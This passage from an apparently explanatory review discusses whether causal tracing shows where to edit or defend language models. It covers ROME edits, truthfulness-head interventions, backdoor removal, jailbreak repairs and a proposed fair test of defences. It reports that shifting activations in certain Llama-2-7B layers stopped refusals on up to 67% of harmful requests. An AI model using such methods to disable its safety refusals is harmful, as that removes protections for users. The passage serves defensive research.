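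$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easiest to rewrite in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, the relationship was slightly negative, with a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, Hase and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

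| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, the tracing result added 0.1 percentage points. This may be partly because nearly every edit worked. Average scores were above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in success to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases.

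The researchers also tried erasing a fact, which is closer to what a defender wants, and three other variants. Tracing never explained more than about three additional percentage points. It did best when the model had to answer correctly despite noise in the name, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment, but even then the choice of layer was a far better guide.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing can show where the model carries a fact without showing where an edit would best change it. Earlier tracing had also helped to identify which token position to edit. Their experiments covered short factual statements in two fairly small models, so they don't establish whether the findings apply to refusals or backdoors.

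Wang and Veitch later strengthened the challenge in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They tried to make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, answer more truthfully. They first repeated an earlier method, which uses probes to choose the 16 heads that best separate true from false answers and adds a fixed vector to each. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken that as good evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

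Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with a change optimised for the task, still confined to 16 heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 single heads, picked at random. Five of these, none of which had scored well with the probes, were each as effective as the model-wide training.

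Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. The original heads had seemed better to edit than random ones because the intervention was weak. The score Wang and Veitch use multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so edits at random heads could not have scored well just by making the model evasive. However, they chose the original heads with probes, not interventions, so the result doesn't directly test whether a location found by patching would be a better place to edit.

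Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern for refusal in their review. When they removed groups of layers from Llama-2-7B, refusals depended most on layer 2 and hardly at all on layers 19 to 32. Yet shifting the activations in layers 22 to 28 alone stopped the model from refusing 55% of harmful requests, compared with 67% for layers 2 to 8. Knowing which layers refusal depends on would therefore have been of little help in predicting where an intervention could change it.

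An engineer may be able to repair a model without finding the cause. SafeSeek's backdoor removals, for instance, didn't depend on ranking components by their effects. The main evidence that finding the cause helps is the NeuroBreak case study, where training that concentrated on the diagnosed neurons worked best, though only against familiar kinds of attack.

### A fair comparison

A direct test would compare three versions of one defence that differ only in how the defenders choose components. The first would use components confirmed by intervention, the second those whose activations change most during attacks, and the third random ones. Each version would have the same number of components and the same amount of training. For detection, the researchers would set thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates on real users' prompts. For patching or editing, they would compare the versions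 at an equal loss of quality on ordinary answers.

The causal version should have its clearest advantage on new attacks, which may produce the same harm without the old symptoms. If it did no better on attack families that nobody used in development, the effort of tracing would be hard to justify. The researchers could then fine-tune the model and repeat the test to see which version lasts longest.

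Such a test would need far more attacks than most causal studies have used. Researchers would need about 1,500 attacks for each version to distinguish reliably between a defence that lets through 5% of attacks and one that lets through 3%. Wagle and colleagues tried their repair on four successful jailbreaks and it failed every time, but a repair that works half the time would also fail four times in a row in about one case in 16.
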